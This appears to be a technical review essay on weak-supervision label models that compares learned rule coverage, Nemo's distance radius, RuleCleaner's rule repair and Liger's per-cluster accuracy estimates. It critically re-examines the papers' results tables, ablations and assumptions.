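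Under the method's assumptions, the coverage probability P(rⱼ = 1 | x) is a lower bound on the probability that the rule's vote is correct, because a vote can still be correct by luck on an input the rule was not written for.

The experiments covered five tasks: sorting questions into six types (Question), tagging words in restaurant queries (MIT-R), detecting spam in YouTube comments and in text messages (SMS), and predicting income from census records. The ten YouTube rules came from the Snorkel tutorial. The table gives F1 for MIT-R and SMS and accuracy for the others. The last four columns show results for classifiers trained on gold labels, either by themselves or combined with the rules' votes. "Reweighting" is an earlier method that learns how much weight to give each noisily labeled example.

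| | Gold training labels | Precision of rules' votes | Majority vote of rules | Gold labels only | With Snorkel's labels | Reweighting | Learned coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 68 | 63.8 | 60.9 | 72.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 84.6 |
| MIT-R | 1,842 | 80.7 | 40.9 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 58.1 | 74.3 |
| YouTube | 100 | 78.6 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 | 94.1 |
| SMS | 69 | 97.3 | 48.4 | 89.0 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 93.2 |
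| Census | 83 | 84.1 | 80.1 | 79.4 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 81.1 |

The gain is large on Question, where the rules were least precise and restricting them could help most. On YouTube and SMS, learned coverage scores less than a point above Snorkel's labels, a difference within one standard deviation across random initializations, and on Census it scores below reweighting. The MIT-R gain is uncertain because the paper's ablation table lists the same method at 73.7, only 0.2 above gold labels alone.

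The number of gold training labels also understates how much labeled data the experiments used. Awasthi and colleagues tuned each method and decided when to stop training using separate validation sets of 500 labeled questions and 5,561 labeled census records. All the methods had the same validation data, so the comparison is fair, but a user with only 68 gold labels could not reproduce it.

The paper also checks the coverage estimates directly, by dropping every test-set vote for which the network predicted rⱼ = 0 and measuring the precision of the rest. Precision exceeded 91% on all five datasets, and on Question it rose from 64% to 98%. That increase requires dropping at least 35% of the votes on Question, even if every dropped vote is wrong. This is good evidence that a network can learn where particular rules fail.

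It is weaker evidence that exemplars make this possible. When Awasthi and colleagues removed the term that sets rⱼ = 1 on exemplars, the score fell from 84.5 to 83.8 on Question, 73.7 to 73.5 on MIT-R and 81.0 to 80.8 on Census, but rose from 93.2 to 93.5 on SMS. The exemplars stayed in the training set as gold labels that agreed with the rule, so the ablation removed only their special status, which seems to matter little. *Semi-Supervised Data Programming with Subset Selection* (2020) provides similar evidence, since its method did better than learned coverage on most of the datasets in its comparison without information about which example belongs to which rule.

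### A radius around the development example

Hsieh, Zhang and Ratner (2022), in *Nemo*, use distance explicitly. Their system, also called Nemo, shows a user one example at a time, such as a product review. The user clicks on a label and on a word that supports it, and Nemo turns the pair into a rule. The review becomes the rule's development example, xⱼ. Nemo then keeps the rule's vote vⱼ(x) only within a radius of that example:

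v′ⱼ(x) = vⱼ(x) if dist(x, xⱼ) ≤ rⱼ, and abstain otherwise.

Here rⱼ is a radius, not a coverage variable. For text, the distance is the cosine distance between word-count vectors that give rare words more weight, so two reviews are close if they share unusual words. The radius is the p-th percentile of the distances from xⱼ to all the training examples. A user picks the p that gives the label model the highest accuracy on a validation set with gold labels.

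Nemo uses the same p for every rule. At p = 30, for example, each rule can vote only on the 30% of the data closest to its development example. This limit suits a rule based on the word "funny", one of the paper's examples, because "funny" is praise in a film review but may be a complaint in a food review. But Nemo restricts a rule based on "excellent" to the same share of the data, even though that word means much the same in both kinds of review.

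The direct evidence that accuracy falls with distance comes from a single plot. For each of 100 rules for Amazon reviews, Hsieh and colleagues sorted the reviews into four bands by distance from the rule's development example. On average, the rules voted more often and more accurately in the closer bands. The paper has no such plot for its other five datasets, and the averages don't show how many rules follow the pattern.

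The pattern could also arise because the share of positive reviews varies with the input. A rule that can only vote "positive" is right exactly as often as the reviews it votes on are positive. If reviews similar to a positive review tend to be positive too, the rule will be more accurate near its development example, even if its keyword means the same thing everywhere and the rule responds to positive and negative reviews the same way everywhere. A radius could still help in that case, but so could a label model that let the share of positives vary.

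The end-to-end experiments, which mostly used a simulated user, test the general idea better. Given an example and its true label, a program listed the words in the example that would make a rule with more than 50% accuracy and picked one of them. It added 50 rules per run, one per round. Every five rounds, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the resulting labels and tested it. The scores below are averages over all these tests and over five runs, so they include tests made when there were only a few rules. They are F1 for SMS and accuracy for the other datasets, including Visual Genome, which is a set of images.

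| | Random examples, no radius | Random examples, radius | Chosen examples, no radius | Chosen examples, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 67.7 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 76.7 |
| Yelp | 65.6 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 79.1 |
| IMDB | 71.1 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| YouTube | 82.4 | 84.1 | 86.3 | 87.2 |
| SMS | 47.9 | 60.9 | 69.0 | 70.4 |
| Visual Genome | 61.5 | 62.5 | 65.4 | 67.0 |

The first two columns show the effect of the radius alone. Hsieh and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11% over the standard pipeline, which matches the average over the five text datasets. With the images included, the average gain is about 9%, or 5.5 points. SMS has a relative gain of 27% and accounts for about half of the text average.

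Nemo's other component decides which examples the user sees. It estimates which rules a user might write after seeing each example, and it favors examples likely to lead to rules that are correct where the label model is uncertain. Without a radius, this selection raised scores by 16% on average. Adding the radius raised them by only about 3% more, ranging from 0.3% on IMDB to 9.5% on Yelp. The two gains evidently overlap, and the paper's headline figure of 20% for the whole system comes more from the choice of examples than from the radius. In a study with 15 human participants, the whole system reached 74.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews, against 66.7% for the standard pipeline, but the study did not test the radius separately.

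The choice of distance also matters. With Euclidean instead of cosine distance, the YouTube score was 81.8, below the standard pipeline's 82.4, despite the paper's claim that the radius helps with either distance. Setting p to 100 would keep every vote and reproduce the standard pipeline, so the tuning must have selected a worse value or covered too few values. The YouTube validation set had only 195 examples.

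Hsieh and colleagues also tried the learned coverage method on rules from randomly selected examples, with a linear classifier in place of the original network. It beat the standard pipeline on four of the six datasets, but on YouTube it scored 68.1, about 14 points below the standard pipeline. A likely reason is that the coverage network had little training data, since each run supplied at most 50 exemplars, and far fewer in its early rounds. Nemo tunes a single number instead, which makes it less flexible but less likely to fail badly.

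*ActiveDP* (2024) combined rules with active learning, in which a model picks individual inputs for a person to label. Its end models were on average 4.4% more accurate than Nemo's. Its accuracy rose steadily as users provided more supervision, while Nemo's fell on some datasets.

### Repairing rules with gold labels

A radius can make a rule abstain but can't change its vote. An expert interviewed for *DALL* (2026), a labeling framework, complained that current systems lack an effective way to create and refine labeling functions. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) presents RuleCleaner, a method for refining existing rules that needs a small set of gold labels but no development examples. One rule in the paper votes "positive" on any product review containing "star" or "stars", including "one star" reviews. RuleCleaner can add a condition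 so that the rule votes "negative" if the review also contains "one".

The first step is to decide which votes on the gold-labeled inputs should change. RuleCleaner solves a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It minimizes the number of changed votes, subject to three requirements:

- at least a share τ_E of the rules vote on each labeled input;
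- at least a share τ_acc of the votes on each labeled input are right;
- at least a share τ_racc of each rule's votes are right.

An example from the paper, recast here as reviews, has three inputs, three rules and all thresholds at 50%. An arrow marks a change.

| | True label | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | positive | negative | negative → abstain | positive |
| Review 2 | negative | abstain → negative | negative | abstain |
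| Review 3 | positive | abstain | negative | abstain → positive |

Before the repair, two of the three votes on review 1 were wrong, and reviews 2 and 3 each had one vote but needed two. Three changes are enough to meet every requirement, although the paper gives the minimum as four. Two wrong votes remain, which Li and colleagues allow deliberately because forcing every rule to be right on every labeled input would encourage overfitting. Based on their experiments, they recommend thresholds of about 0.7, higher than in this example.

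The second step is to find conditions that produce the chosen votes. RuleCleaner represents each rule as a decision tree and extends its branches with tests, such as whether the text contains a certain word. At each point it picks the test that best separates inputs that should get different votes, as measured by Gini impurity. For a group of inputs, this is 1 − Σp², where p is the share of the group that should get a given vote. It is 0 when all the inputs should get the same vote and 0.5 when they are evenly split between two votes. For the "stars" rule, testing for "one" may split the labeled reviews into two groups that each have an impurity of 0.

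Such conditions always exist if any two texts differ in at least one word. The repaired rules are therefore guaranteed to fit the gold labels, but the new conditions may not hold on other texts, because a word may separate two labeled reviews by coincidence. On news articles, the average repaired rule grew from 16 nodes with 20 gold labels to 28 nodes with 40. Li and colleagues take the fact that rule size less than doubled when the number of labels doubled as a sign that the rules did not overfit, but accuracy on unlabeled data is the better test.

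On that test, repair raised accuracy on eight of nine datasets with Snorkel as the label model, even with small samples of gold labels. Accuracy also rose on eight of nine when GPT-4 had written the rules. One of GPT-4's rules labeled any text message containing words such as "call" or "message" as "not spam", although these words are common in spam. The repair corrected this rule.

Half the labeled inputs in each sample were ones that the label model had gotten right, and half were ones it had gotten wrong. If a label model is 80% accurate, a user needs about 100 gold labels to find 20 of its errors, so collecting a balanced sample of 40 inputs requires labeling about 100.

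Results with other label models put the gains in perspective. MeTaL, like FlyingSquid, estimates source accuracies from agreement.

| | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| MeTaL | 0.538 | 0.693 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.566 | 0.672 |
| FlyingSquid | 0.619 | 0.688 |
| Majority vote | 0.685 | 0.690 |

The improvements of 15.5, 10.5 and 6.9 for the first three models are differences in percentage points, although the paper describes them as relative gains. More importantly, majority vote on the original rules already scored 0.685, and the best result after repair is less than a percentage point higher. On these data, repair mostly helped label models that had been weighting the rules badly. A user could have had nearly the same accuracy by giving every rule the same weight, without using any gold labels.

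Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4-turbo, now several generations old, to repair the rules. On a fake-news dataset, its repairs raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.81, while RuleCleaner reached 0.92. On Amazon reviews, they raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70, while RuleCleaner reached 0.77. The model tended to add synonyms, such as extending a rule about the word "talks" to "negotiations" and "discussions". Adding synonyms makes a rule label more inputs, but a rule that already labels too many needs exceptions.

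### Dropping a vote or reducing its weight

Nemo either keeps a vote or drops it. A graded alternative would weight every vote by its accuracy at that distance. Suppose source 1 is right 90% of the time near its development example and 60% of the time far from it, while source 2 is right 70% of the time everywhere. Suppose also that the classes are balanced and the errors independent. Far from source 1's development example, a cut-off leaves only source 2, whose label is right with probability 0.70. With graded accuracies, that probability would be 0.78 when source 1 agrees and 0.61 when it disagrees. The most probable label is the same either way, so the cut-off doesn't reduce accuracy, though it makes the probabilities less informative. If source 1 were instead given a pooled accuracy of 0.75 everywhere, its vote would wrongly override source 2's when the two disagreed in this region.

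The cut-off does more harm when no other source votes, because a lone vote with 60% accuracy is better than no vote. Lone votes are common. In the SMS task, rules cover 40% of the unlabeled messages, but *Self-Training with Weak Supervision* (2021), which reused the same rules, reports that two or more rules vote on only 9%. Most covered messages therefore have only one vote, and dropping it leaves them with none. Combining weak votes also increases accuracy, since the majority of five independent sources with 60% accuracy is right 68% of the time.

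How useful a dropped vote would have been depends on the kind of error the rule makes. An end model can average out random mistakes, but it learns mistakes that depend on the input. Dropping votes on distant inputs is therefore safer for a rule like the one about "funny". Where a rule is right less than half the time, the best response is to reverse its vote, which is possible with RuleCleaner but not with a radius.

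A cut-off also leaves the label model with less evidence. Agreement-based methods learn only from inputs on which more than one source votes. If two rules each keep their votes on half the data, and the halves are unrelated, the number of inputs on which both vote falls to about a quarter of what it was. *Train and You'll Miss It* (2020) instead extends a source's votes to nearby inputs on which it abstained, but those added votes are less accurate.

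A cut-off has the advantage of needing little estimation. Nemo fits one percentile for all its rules, whereas a graded model must estimate how fast each source's accuracy falls. Learned coverage lies between a cut-off and a graded model. To label a new input, it drops rules with a coverage probability of 0.5 or less, weights the rest by that probability, and combines them with the classifier.

### Sources without a development example

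A prompted language model often has no development example. In *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026), one model proposes passages in humanitarian documents that may mention a dataset, and a large language model judges each candidate in context. Nobody derived that judge from a particular document, so there is no point from which to measure a radius. A user could measure distance from any worked examples in a prompt, but neither Nemo nor the other two papers tested whether a model's accuracy declines with that distance.

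Learned coverage should transfer more easily, since it worked almost as well without special treatment of exemplars. Each rule in that method votes for one fixed label, but the implication loss would work equally well with whatever label the language model gives to x. The method would still need gold labels on inputs where the model errs. With a single source, it would also lose the information from conflicts between rules.

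RuleCleaner can treat any program as a black box and add conditions to its output, so in principle it could repair a prompted model's votes. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as a labeler but did not try to repair its votes. GPT-4o was the most accurate method on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, which involves relations between chemicals and proteins, its accuracy was only 27.4%, against 37.9% for repaired rules. They suspect that the specialized terminology caused the errors. If so, conditions that check for particular words could flag such passages, but they would be poor at catching errors that depend on a passage's structure rather than its vocabulary.

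## Estimating accuracy separately in each cluster of an embedding space

Learned coverage, Nemo and RuleCleaner all use gold labels or development examples to find the inputs on which a rule fails. *Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022) presents Liger, a system that instead uses the votes themselves to estimate how a rule's accuracy varies across inputs. Liger divides a dataset into clusters of similar inputs and applies the triplet formula to each cluster separately. The clusters come from the embeddings of a large pretrained model, so nobody has to define a slice or guess which inputs a source gets wrong. Liger also uses the embeddings to fill in abstentions, by copying a source's votes to nearby inputs.

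### A label model whose parameters depend on the input

Liger's model gives the joint probability of the true label y and the votes v₁, …, vₘ at an input x:

Pr(y, votes | x) = (1/Z) · exp[ θ_y(x)·y + Σ θᵢ(x)·vᵢ·y + Σ φᵢ(x)·1{vᵢ = 0} ].

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term θ_y(x) sets the share of positives among inputs like x, and φᵢ(x) sets how often source i abstains on those inputs. When source i votes, its accuracy parameter is aᵢ(x) = tanh θᵢ(x). A source that is right 90% of the time near one comment and 60% near another has θᵢ = 1.10 at the first and 0.20 at the second. If none of these parameters changed with x, the formula would describe a standard label model.

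The model still assumes that the sources are conditionally independent given both the label and the input, which is a weaker assumption than the standard one. The earlier two-region example satisfies it, even though the sources' errors are correlated over the pooled data.

Each input occurs only once, so Liger cannot estimate θᵢ(x) at every x. It estimates one set of parameters per cluster instead, in four steps:

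1. It copies each source's votes to nearby inputs on which the source abstained.
2. It runs K-means on the embeddings. This algorithm places s centers, assigns every input to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its inputs, and repeats.
3. Within each cluster, it measures how often each source votes and how often each pair of sources agrees when both vote. It applies the triplet formula to each source with every possible pair of other sources and averages the results.
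4. It combines the votes on an input using the parameters of that input's cluster.

For a cluster C with a share π_C of positives, in which source i is right with probability pᵢ,C, the last step amounts to

log-odds of y = +1: log[π_C/(1 − π_C)] + Σ vᵢ · log[pᵢ,C/(1 − pᵢ,C)].

This is the weighted vote of the standard model, except that the share of positives and every weight can differ between clusters. Liger uses the result as its prediction, without training an end model.

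### Copying votes to nearby inputs

The copying step comes from Epoxy, an earlier system by many of the same researchers, described in *Train and You'll Miss It*. Epoxy doesn't use clusters and estimates one accuracy for each source. Suppose a source votes "negative" on reviews with the words "awful" or "terrible" and abstains on one with the word "horrible". Epoxy finds the nearest review on which the source voted and copies that vote to the new review if the two are within a radius rᵢ, which can differ between sources. Otherwise the source still abstains. Nemo also uses a radius, but to remove a rule's votes on inputs far from the example that inspired the rule.

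A larger radius adds more votes but less accurate ones. Across nine combinations of task and embedding, covering six tasks, Epoxy scored 4.1 points higher on average than the plain label model of Fu and colleagues, with gains from 0.9 to 14.6. Using one radius for all the sources lowered Epoxy's scores by 3.0 points on average. Neural networks trained on Epoxy's labels also did better than those trained on the plain label model's labels in all nine combinations, although some of the differences were as small as 0.1 points.

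Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on how accurate the copied votes are. Let aᵢ be the source's accuracy parameter on inputs where it votes by itself, and let āᵢ(r) be the accuracy parameter of the votes it gains by copying within radius r. Then

āᵢ(r) ≥ aᵢ − (1 + βᵢ) · M(r).

M(r) is an upper bound on the probability that an input on which the source votes has a neighbor within r on which it abstains and whose true label is different. βᵢ is the source's accuracy parameter on the inputs that have such a neighbor. If the source is right 90% of the time both overall and on those inputs, aᵢ and βᵢ are both 0.8. When M(r) is 0.1, the copied votes then have an accuracy parameter of at least 0.8 − 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.62, which means that at least 81% of them are right. The guarantee falls to 63% when M(r) is 0.3, and is no better than chance when M(r) is 0.45.

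A second theorem shows that extending source i reduces the remaining uncertainty about the label, measured as entropy, by at least 2qᵢ(1 − p₋ᵢ)² · āᵢ(r)². Here qᵢ is the share of inputs that gain a vote, and p₋ᵢ is the probability that the other sources already assign to the correct label there. Copying votes therefore helps most where the other sources leave the label uncertain. Because the formula squares āᵢ(r), reliably wrong votes reduce the uncertainty as much as reliably right ones, provided the label model accounts for their being wrong. Liger cannot detect that they are wrong.

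Counting copied votes as new ones also overstates the evidence. In the Weather task, the original sources voted on an average of 8.8% of the 187 training inputs, or about 16 each. Liger raised coverage by 90 percentage points, so each original vote became about 11. If two sources both copy their votes from the same tweet, their agreement on the new tweet repeats one that the formula has already counted, so it doesn't reduce sampling error the way new votes would.

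### The trade-off in the number of clusters

Clustering works only if accuracy changes gradually across the embedding space. Chen and colleagues make this precise with three constants. For any two inputs x and x′ whose embeddings are a distance ρ apart:

- the share of positives differs by at most K_y·ρ;
- the probability that a source votes "positive", given the true label and that it votes at all, differs by at most K_λ·ρ;
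- the probability that a source votes at all differs by at most K_λ,₀·ρ.

If K_y is 0.5, for example, two inputs 0.1 apart can differ by at most 5 percentage points in their chance of being positive. When the constants are small, a cluster's average is a good approximation for every input in it.

Theorem 1 uses these constants to bound the label model's expected cross-entropy loss, before any copying of votes, by a sum of three main terms. With m sources, n inputs and s clusters of equal size, they are

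- bias ≤ 2d · (K_y + mK_λ + mK_λ,₀);
- variance ≤ (ms/n) · { [3α(1 − b²) / (8b²(1 − a²))] · (1/b⁴ + 2/b²) + 1 };
- irreducible error = H(y | votes, x).

The bias arises because Liger uses a cluster's averages in place of the values at x. It depends on d, the average cluster diameter, where a cluster's diameter is the distance between its two farthest points. Using more clusters usually makes them smaller, which lowers the bias, but it also leaves fewer inputs in each, and the variance bound grows in proportion to s/n. The number of clusters does not affect the irreducible error, which is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if every parameter were known exactly.

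In the variance bound, α measures how rarely the sources vote, a is the highest accuracy parameter of any source in any cluster, and b is the lowest average agreement between any two sources in any cluster. The term with b dominates, and halving b multiplies the leading part of that term by about 64. A single cluster with two weak sources is therefore enough to make the bound loose.

The theorem shows the direction of the trade-off, but its bounds can be too loose to predict the error. With ten sources that never abstain and are right 80% of the time in each of five clusters, and 10,000 inputs in total, a is 0.6, b is 0.36 and the variance bound is about 1.5. A label model that gave every input a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of only 0.69. The bias bound has a similar problem with keyword rules. If a rule votes exactly when a comment contains "http", its probability of voting jumps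 from 0 to 1 between two comments that may be close together. If they are 0.01 apart, K_λ,₀ is at least 100.

Chen and colleagues confirmed the trade-off on synthetic data. They drew 1,000 points from each of two distributions with different source accuracies, and the loss was lowest with two clusters. A single cluster combined the two distributions, and four or eight clusters had too few points each. But the researchers split the data along the true boundary themselves, so the test doesn't show whether K-means would have found that boundary.

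A cluster whose inputs come mostly from one region can still produce the wrong label. In the two-region example, when sources 1 and 2 vote positive in region B and source 3 votes negative, clusters that matched the regions exactly would lower the probability of a positive label from the pooled model's 0.82 to the correct 0.36. A cluster with 80% of its inputs from B and 20% from A gives 0.66, so the most probable label is still positive. It becomes negative, which is correct, only when about 94% of the cluster comes from B. K-means groups inputs by whatever the embedding represents, such as topic or style, so its clusters need not follow the boundaries where a source's accuracy changes.

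There is limited evidence that accuracy is smooth in an embedding space. Chen and colleagues measured how often nearby inputs have different true labels. When the task was to find basketball videos, the image model CLIP had the smoothest embeddings of the four kinds they compared, and Liger scored highest with it. Smoothness also explains a result on Spouse, where the task is to decide whether two people named in a sentence are married. One sentence can name several pairs of people, so the dataset contains identical sentences with different labels, and identical sentences have identical embeddings. Adding a question about the specific pair to the end of each sentence gave them different embeddings and raised F1 from 48.5 to 52.2. However, these measurements concern the labels and provide little evidence about the accuracy of the sources.

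Shin and colleagues call Liger's smoothness assumption strong, and they come closer to testing it. On the Adult census data, they plotted each source's accuracy against distance from a center point and found that accuracy declined. But they chose the center by searching for the neighborhood where the source was most accurate, and accuracy would tend to fall with distance from such a point even if it varied without any pattern.

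### Results on six tasks

The main experiments used the same three text tasks and three video tasks as the Epoxy paper. The text tasks are Spam, which uses YouTube comments; Weather, which concerns the sentiment of tweets about the weather; and Spouse, which concerns marriages in news articles. The video tasks are finding basketball videos, commercials in television news, and rallies in tennis matches. The text embeddings came from OpenAI's GPT-3 Ada model and the image embeddings from CLIP. Both date from 2021 or 2022 and are now several generations old.

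The table gives accuracy for Spam and Weather and F1 for the rest. An adapter here is a linear classifier that takes the embedding as input.

| | Plain label model | Adapter on plain label model's labels | Adapter on gold labels | Liger | Adapter on gold and Liger's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 83.6 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| Weather | 78.0 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| Spouse | 47.0 | 17.1 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 49.6 |
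| Basketball | 27.9 | 48.9 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 79.5 |
| Commercial | 88.4 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| Tennis | 82.0 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 84.0 |

Liger beat the plain label model on every task, by 14.1 points on average. Basketball accounts for half of that lead, and the average over the other five tasks is 8.6 points. The adapter trained on the plain label model's labels is a tougher comparison because it also uses the embeddings. Liger beat it by 11.8 points on average, and about half of that lead comes from Spouse. The adapter was slightly better on Tennis.

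The paper lists Liger among the methods that have access only to weak sources, but Liger also needed a hand-labeled development set. Chen and colleagues used this set to estimate the share of positives in each cluster, which the theory takes as known. They also used it to choose the number of clusters, trying every value from one to ten, and to tune the radii, first with one value for all the sources and then with separate adjustments for some of them. The radii have no obvious default, since the minimum cosine similarity for copying a vote was, for most sources, 0.2 on Weather, 0.84 on Spam and 0.93 on Spouse.

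The development sets ranged from 50 examples for Weather to 9,479 for Commercial. Weather had only 187 training examples, so a user would have labeled about one tweet by hand for every four that Liger labeled automatically.

A user could instead have trained the adapter directly on those gold labels. That adapter was within 0.6 points of Liger on Spam, Commercial and Tennis, and almost 10 points better on Basketball, but Liger was much better on Weather and Spouse. On Spouse, a linear classifier seems unable to extract the answer from the embedding at all, while the labeling functions contain knowledge about how articles describe marriages. The best use of the gold labels may be to combine them with Liger's output, as in the last column. That combination scored 7.2 points higher on average than the adapter trained on gold labels alone, but only 1.8 points higher when Spouse is excluded.

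### How much came from local accuracy

Chen and colleagues also ran Liger without clusters, without copied votes, and without either. The numbers in parentheses are the best values of s.

| | Neither | Clusters only | Copied votes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 83.6 | 92.0 (7) | 94.0 | 95.0 (2) |
| Weather | 78.0 | 94.0 (5) | 96.0 | 98.0 (3) |
| Spouse | 47.0 | 49.3 (5) | 50.0 | 52.2 (6) |
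| Basketball | 27.9 | 21.9 (2) | 69.6 | 69.6 (2) |
| Commercial | 88.4 | 91.4 (5) | 92.3 | 93.5 (3) |
| Tennis | 82.0 | 81.3 (2) | 83.3 | 83.3 (1) |

Averaged over the six tasks, copying votes alone adds 13.1 points and clustering alone adds 3.8. The paper's text swaps these figures, giving 13.1 for partitioning and 3.8 for extensions, which makes local accuracy look like the main source of the gains. Once votes have been copied, clustering adds only 1.1 points. The Basketball task widens the gap between the two methods. Without it, copying alone adds 7.3 points and clustering alone adds 5.8, but clustering still adds only 1.3 on top of copying.

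Some of the remaining gains are also very small in absolute terms. The Weather test set has 50 tweets, so the difference between 96 and 98 is one tweet. On Tennis, the best number of clusters was one, which means that each source had a single accuracy for the whole dataset, exactly as in the standard model. (The paper's appendix gives two clusters for Tennis and eight for Spouse, without explaining the difference.)

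Clustering without copied votes did worse than the plain label model on Basketball and Tennis. The search over the number of clusters, s, included s = 1, which reproduces the plain model, so tuning on the development set must have selected a larger s that then did worse on the test set. Choosing s is evidently risky when gold labels are scarce. Basketball had 212 development examples, and only 12% of that dataset is positive.

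Liger copies votes in essentially the same way as Epoxy, from the single nearest input on which the source voted, but uses newer embeddings. Copying added 13.1 points on average with GPT-3 and CLIP, and 4.1 with BERT and two older image models. Better embeddings therefore probably explain more of Liger's improvement over Epoxy than clustering does.

Even the gain from clusters may come from each cluster's share of positives rather than from local accuracy. Liger estimates this share from gold labels and uses it in every prediction. When all the sources abstain, the share alone decides the label. If 90% of the development comments in a cluster are spam, Liger will label a comment there as spam unless the votes are strong enough to outweigh that share. The shares act as a small classifier trained on gold labels, and they would improve predictions even if each source's accuracy were the same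 in every cluster.

The Weather results suggest that this can happen in practice. If the sources choose their tweets independently of one another, an average pair votes together on only one or two of the 187 training tweets. In the version with clusters only, Liger split those tweets into five groups, leaving most pairs with no shared votes in a given group. The triplet formula therefore had almost no data, yet accuracy rose from 78 to 94. An experiment that varied only the share of positives between clusters, while keeping one accuracy per source, could separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

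Liger's formula may also not work for keyword rules that can vote for only one class, like all ten in Spam. Where two such rules both vote, they either always agree or always disagree, so the average product of their votes is 1 or −1. The formula takes absolute values, so it would return an accuracy parameter of 1 for every such rule in every cluster. Chen and colleagues describe their sources in general as "unimodal", which probably means that each votes for only one class. The code presumably treats these rules differently, since two rules that contradict each other can't both be perfectly accurate, but the paper doesn't explain how.

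A later experiment by an overlapping team, in *Embroid* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2023), comes close to testing clusters alone. It ran Liger on the answers of five language models from 2021 and 2022, including GPT-3.5. The 95 tasks were yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether a contract clause grants audit rights. The two models available only through a paid interface answered just 12 of them. For each model, the sources were three versions of the prompt with different worked examples. A prompted model answers every question, so Liger has no abstentions to fill and only the clusters can affect the results.

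Estimating accuracies separately in each cluster made almost no difference to F1. Averaged over the five models, F1 was 60.6 with Liger, 60.7 with one accuracy per source and 59.8 with a majority vote. The setting was difficult for any method based on agreement, because three prompts to the same model are likely to share errors. The datasets were also small, with 108 to 3,308 texts each.

Embroid, the method the paper introduces, averages the model's answers to each prompt over the texts with the most similar embeddings and treats the result as an additional source. With three prompts and up to three embeddings, the average F1 rose to 72.6. The gain again came from using neighbors' votes rather than from estimating accuracy more locally.

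However, neighbors help only where the source is usually right. The theory behind Embroid requires accuracy in the neighborhood to be above one half. If a model is right on 30% of the texts in a region, and its errors are independent, the majority of its answers on 11 neighbors with the same true label will be wrong 92% of the time, compared with 70% for a single answer.

### Where sources are wrong together

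The triplet formula has the same weakness. Suppose that three independent sources are each right only 30% of the time in some cluster. Their accuracy parameters are all −0.4, so the average product of any two votes is (−0.4)² = 0.16. Three sources that are right 70% of the time have accuracy parameters of 0.4 and produce the same 0.16. In both cases the formula gives

|a| = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.16) = 0.4.

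Liger assumes that every source is better than chance in every cluster, so it estimates an accuracy of 70%. If the classes are balanced and all three sources vote positive, it assigns the positive label a probability of 0.93, when the correct probability is 0.07. Over the whole cluster, the majority vote is correct 22% of the time, but Liger's accuracy estimate implies 78%.

Neither more data nor a better formula for the same votes would help. If every true label in the cluster were reversed and the votes stayed the same, a source that was right 30% of the time would be right 70% of the time, and the share of positives would change from π to 1 − π. The vote matrix would be identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the votes can tell them apart.

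The standard label model relies on a similar assumption, but only for the dataset as a whole. A source that is right 80% of the time overall but 30% of the time in one small cluster satisfies the standard assumption and violates Liger's. Liger requires a separate assumption for each source in each cluster, which comes to 54 assumptions for Spouse and 309 for Weather. Smaller clusters make it more likely that a source falls below chance in one of them. Local estimates are therefore least safe when a source's accuracy varies so much that it drops below chance in some clusters, even though they are meant to detect such variation.

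Snorkel AI's interview about the paper, *How Foundation Models bolster programmatic labeling* (2023), includes such a case. Alex Ratner, the company's chief executive, describes a rule that votes "spam" on emails containing "wire transfer". He suggests that the rule may work well on email in general but indicate "quite the opposite" in certain emails. Mayee Chen agrees that this is the kind of problem Liger addresses. If the rule only became less reliable in those emails, Liger could in principle detect it. But if the phrase indicated legitimate email there, Liger's assumption would exclude the correct answer.

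Some cases are easier, but Liger discards the information needed to solve them by taking absolute values. Suppose source 1 is right 30% of the time in a cluster while sources 2 and 3 are right 80% of the time. The average product of votes is −0.24 for source 1 with either of the others and 0.36 for sources 2 and 3, so source 1 tends to contradict two sources that tend to agree with each other. If we assume that most sources are better than chance, we could conclude that source 1's accuracy parameter is −0.4. Liger drops the signs, so here too it estimates source 1's accuracy as 70%.

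Unequal classes can help show whether sources are above or below chance, even when all of them are below. Suppose 90% of the inputs in a cluster are positive. A source that is right 70% of the time on each class votes positive on 66% of the inputs, while one that is right 30% of the time on each class votes positive on 34%. Liger already has an estimate of each cluster's share of positives, but its accuracy formula doesn't use that estimate.

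Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) do use this information in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Their system, Weaver, combines the verdicts of up to 33 AI verifiers to pick the best of many answers from a language model. It estimates error rates for each verifier that, together with the share of answers that are correct, must match how often that verifier accepts answers as well as how often pairs of verifiers agree. Matching the acceptance rates rules out the reversed solution when the share of correct answers is not one half. Weaver estimates that share from gold labels on 1% of the queries and discards low-quality verifiers before fitting the model. In one experiment, Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted separate models to as many as five clusters of queries, but they grouped the queries by their true difficulty, which a user would not know.

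Estimating accuracy separately in each cluster does not help when sources share a misleading cue. Suppose three spam rules all respond to the same style of writing. Each gives the label that the style suggests on 95% of the comments in a cluster and, independently of the others, the opposite label on the remaining 5%. The average product of two votes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the formula returns an accuracy parameter of 0.9, or 95% accuracy. That number measures how closely the rules follow the style, not how often they are right. If the style suggests the correct label for 90% of comments in one cluster and 50% in another, each rule is right on 86% of comments in the first and 50% in the second. Liger would estimate 95% for both and miss the difference.

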